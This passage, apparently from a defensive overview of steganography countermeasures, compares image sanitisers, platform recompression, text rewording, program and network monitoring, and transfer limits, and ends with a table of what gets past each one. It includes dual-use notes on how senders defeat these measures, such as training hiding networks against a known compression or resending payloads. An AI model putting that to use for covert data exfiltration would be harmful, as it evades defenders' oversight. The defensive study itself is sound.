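The first column of results depends on a strange cut-off. Frants and Agaian counted a payload as recovered if up to 48% of its bits were wrong, although random guessing gets only 50% wrong. They say this matched the success of Pulsar's error correction. But if a random 47% of the bits are wrong, even a perfect error-correcting code could get only about 21 bytes of information through an 8,192-byte payload, which is enough for an encryption key but not for a program.

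The gentler treatments may therefore work much better than their scores suggest. JPEG at quality 90 and the colour version caused almost the same share of wrong bits, and JPEG was about 45 times as fast. The colour version changed the picture less, but it used the same diffusion model as the sender, an advantage that a real defender might lack.

Other sanitisers learn what clean images look like. In *SUDS*, Robinette, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a network only on clean images. It compresses each image into 128 numbers and rebuilds it from them, which leaves little room for a hidden picture. On images of handwritten digits, it removed pictures hidden by lowest-bit replacement and by two neural networks, whereas adding random noise left the hidden digits recognisable.

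The network rebuilt more complex images poorly, so *Sanitizing Hidden Information with Diffusion Models* (Robinette, Moyer and Johnson, 2023) replaced it with a diffusion model, which adds a lot of noise and then estimates the clean picture. The model was tested on 1,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels for each of the same three hiding methods. The correlation between the hidden picture and what the recipient recovered, where 1 is a perfect match, fell to 0.25 or less for all three. Random noise left correlations of 0.50 and 0.39 for the two neural methods.

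Too little noise left the hidden picture visible, and too much blurred the sanitised picture. At the chosen setting, pixel values typically differed from the cover's by 12 to 15 brightness levels, several times as much as with JPEG compression in Frants and Agaian's test. Larger images of 128 by 128 pixels took about two seconds each, so a million would take over three weeks on one processor. JPEG compression, at two milliseconds per image, would take about half an hour. Robinette and colleagues did not compare their sanitiser with JPEG compression, so their results do not show that the extra time is worthwhile.

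All these treatments can damage something the defender wants to keep. Small changes could matter in a medical scan or a photograph used as evidence. A strong sanitiser can also strip invisible watermarks. Because the treatment raises no alarm, the defender never learns that someone was hiding data.

### Platforms that already process images

Social media sites often compress uploads to save space, which may destroy hidden data. Sun and colleagues uploaded ten DeepMIH images to each of X, Instagram and Facebook, downloaded them and tried to recover the hidden pictures. The hidden pictures survived on X and Instagram, which did not compress the images further in this test, but not on Facebook, which did. The test used only ten images per site and one hiding method, so it does not establish how these platforms treat other file sizes or formats, and a platform can change its processing at any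 time.

A sender who knows how a platform processes images can also train a hiding network to withstand that processing. When Sun and colleagues did this for Facebook, the average error in the recovered pictures fell from 73 brightness levels to 16. Many pictures are recognisable with that much error, but it is far too much for program code.

They therefore recommend that platforms vary their compression at random. A sender can work out a fixed procedure by comparing uploaded and downloaded images, and then train a network to withstand it. If the settings change each time, the network has to withstand all of them, which probably means hiding less data or altering the cover more. Their experiment used one fixed procedure, so it does not show how large this effect would be. If the range includes mild settings, a sender could also send the same payload several times until one copy is compressed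 mildly.

### Rewording text

For text, the equivalent of compression is to have a person or a language model reword it. This could destroy the hidden message even if the scheme is perfectly secure, meaning no detector can catch it. If a defender changes "large" to "big" in the first sentence, the recipient misreads that choice and may then compute the wrong word probabilities for the rest of the text, because each probability depends on the words before it. Senders can add redundancy so that part of the message survives, but this requires a longer text.

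Rewording text is more disruptive than compressing a photograph, because readers notice changed words more readily than small changes in brightness. A new phrase can change the meaning of a contract, a quotation or a medical instruction, and people may object to a platform that rewrites their messages. Rewording also fails when the hidden message lies in the meaning, as Anderson and Petitcolas's censor found after changing "dead" to "deceased". Standardising spaces and removing invisible characters is nearly harmless, but it affects only payloads hidden in those features.

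### Watching programs, networks and file transfers

Hidden data has no effect until someone extracts it, and a defender who controls the recipient's computer can watch for that step. In the malware cases described earlier, the extraction program had to run on the victim's machine. A company that lets only approved programs run could block it regardless of the hiding method. Investigators who find a hiding app on a suspect's phone know which signature or classifier to try on the pictures.

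Network behaviour can add to weak evidence from an image. In the opening example, a HUGO image was about 5.5 times as likely as a cover to set off the detector (33% against 5.9%), so an alert raised the odds of hidden data from 1 to 10,000 to about 1 to 1,800. Suppose that images with hidden data are also 1,000 times as likely as covers to arrive in a suspicious way, such as through a program that doesn't normally download pictures. If the two signs are independent, an image that shows both has odds of about 1 to 1.8, or a 36% chance of carrying hidden data, with most of the increase coming from the behaviour.

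A defender can limit file transfers to reduce how much a sender can leak, even without detecting anything. If an employee may send ten images of 512 by 512 pixels a day and hides 0.1 bits per pixel in each, about 33 kilobytes leak each day. That is enough for passwords, but a one-gigabyte database would take over 80 years. A company can also convert outgoing pictures to JPEG or block attachments to personal accounts. An employee who sends many more pictures to compensate attracts attention and gives the company more files for pooled detection.

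### Which measures depend on the hiding method?

| Measure | Does it depend on the hiding method? | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained detector | Strongly | Methods with unfamiliar traces |
| Signature check | Completely, since it finds only one tool | Any other tool |
| Rebuilding the file | Only on whether the data lies outside the picture | Data in the pixels |
| Compression, resizing or noise | Partly | Methods designed to withstand the processing |
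| Learned sanitiser | Partly | Robust methods, if the treatment is mild |
| Rewording | Partly | Messages carried by the meaning, or with enough redundancy |
| Monitoring programs and networks | Hardly | Extraction on a computer the defender cannot see |
| Limits on file transfers | Not at all | Small payloads in permitted files |

A company that controls its computers and network can use nearly all of these measures, and can rely mainly on the ones that do not depend on the hiding method. A social media platform has fewer options because users extract the data on their own devices, but it can easily rebuild and compress every upload. A service that has to deliver pictures unaltered, such as a medical archive, cannot do that. It can still remove data stored outside the picture, but for data in the pixels it has to rely on detectors and on limits on who may upload and download files.
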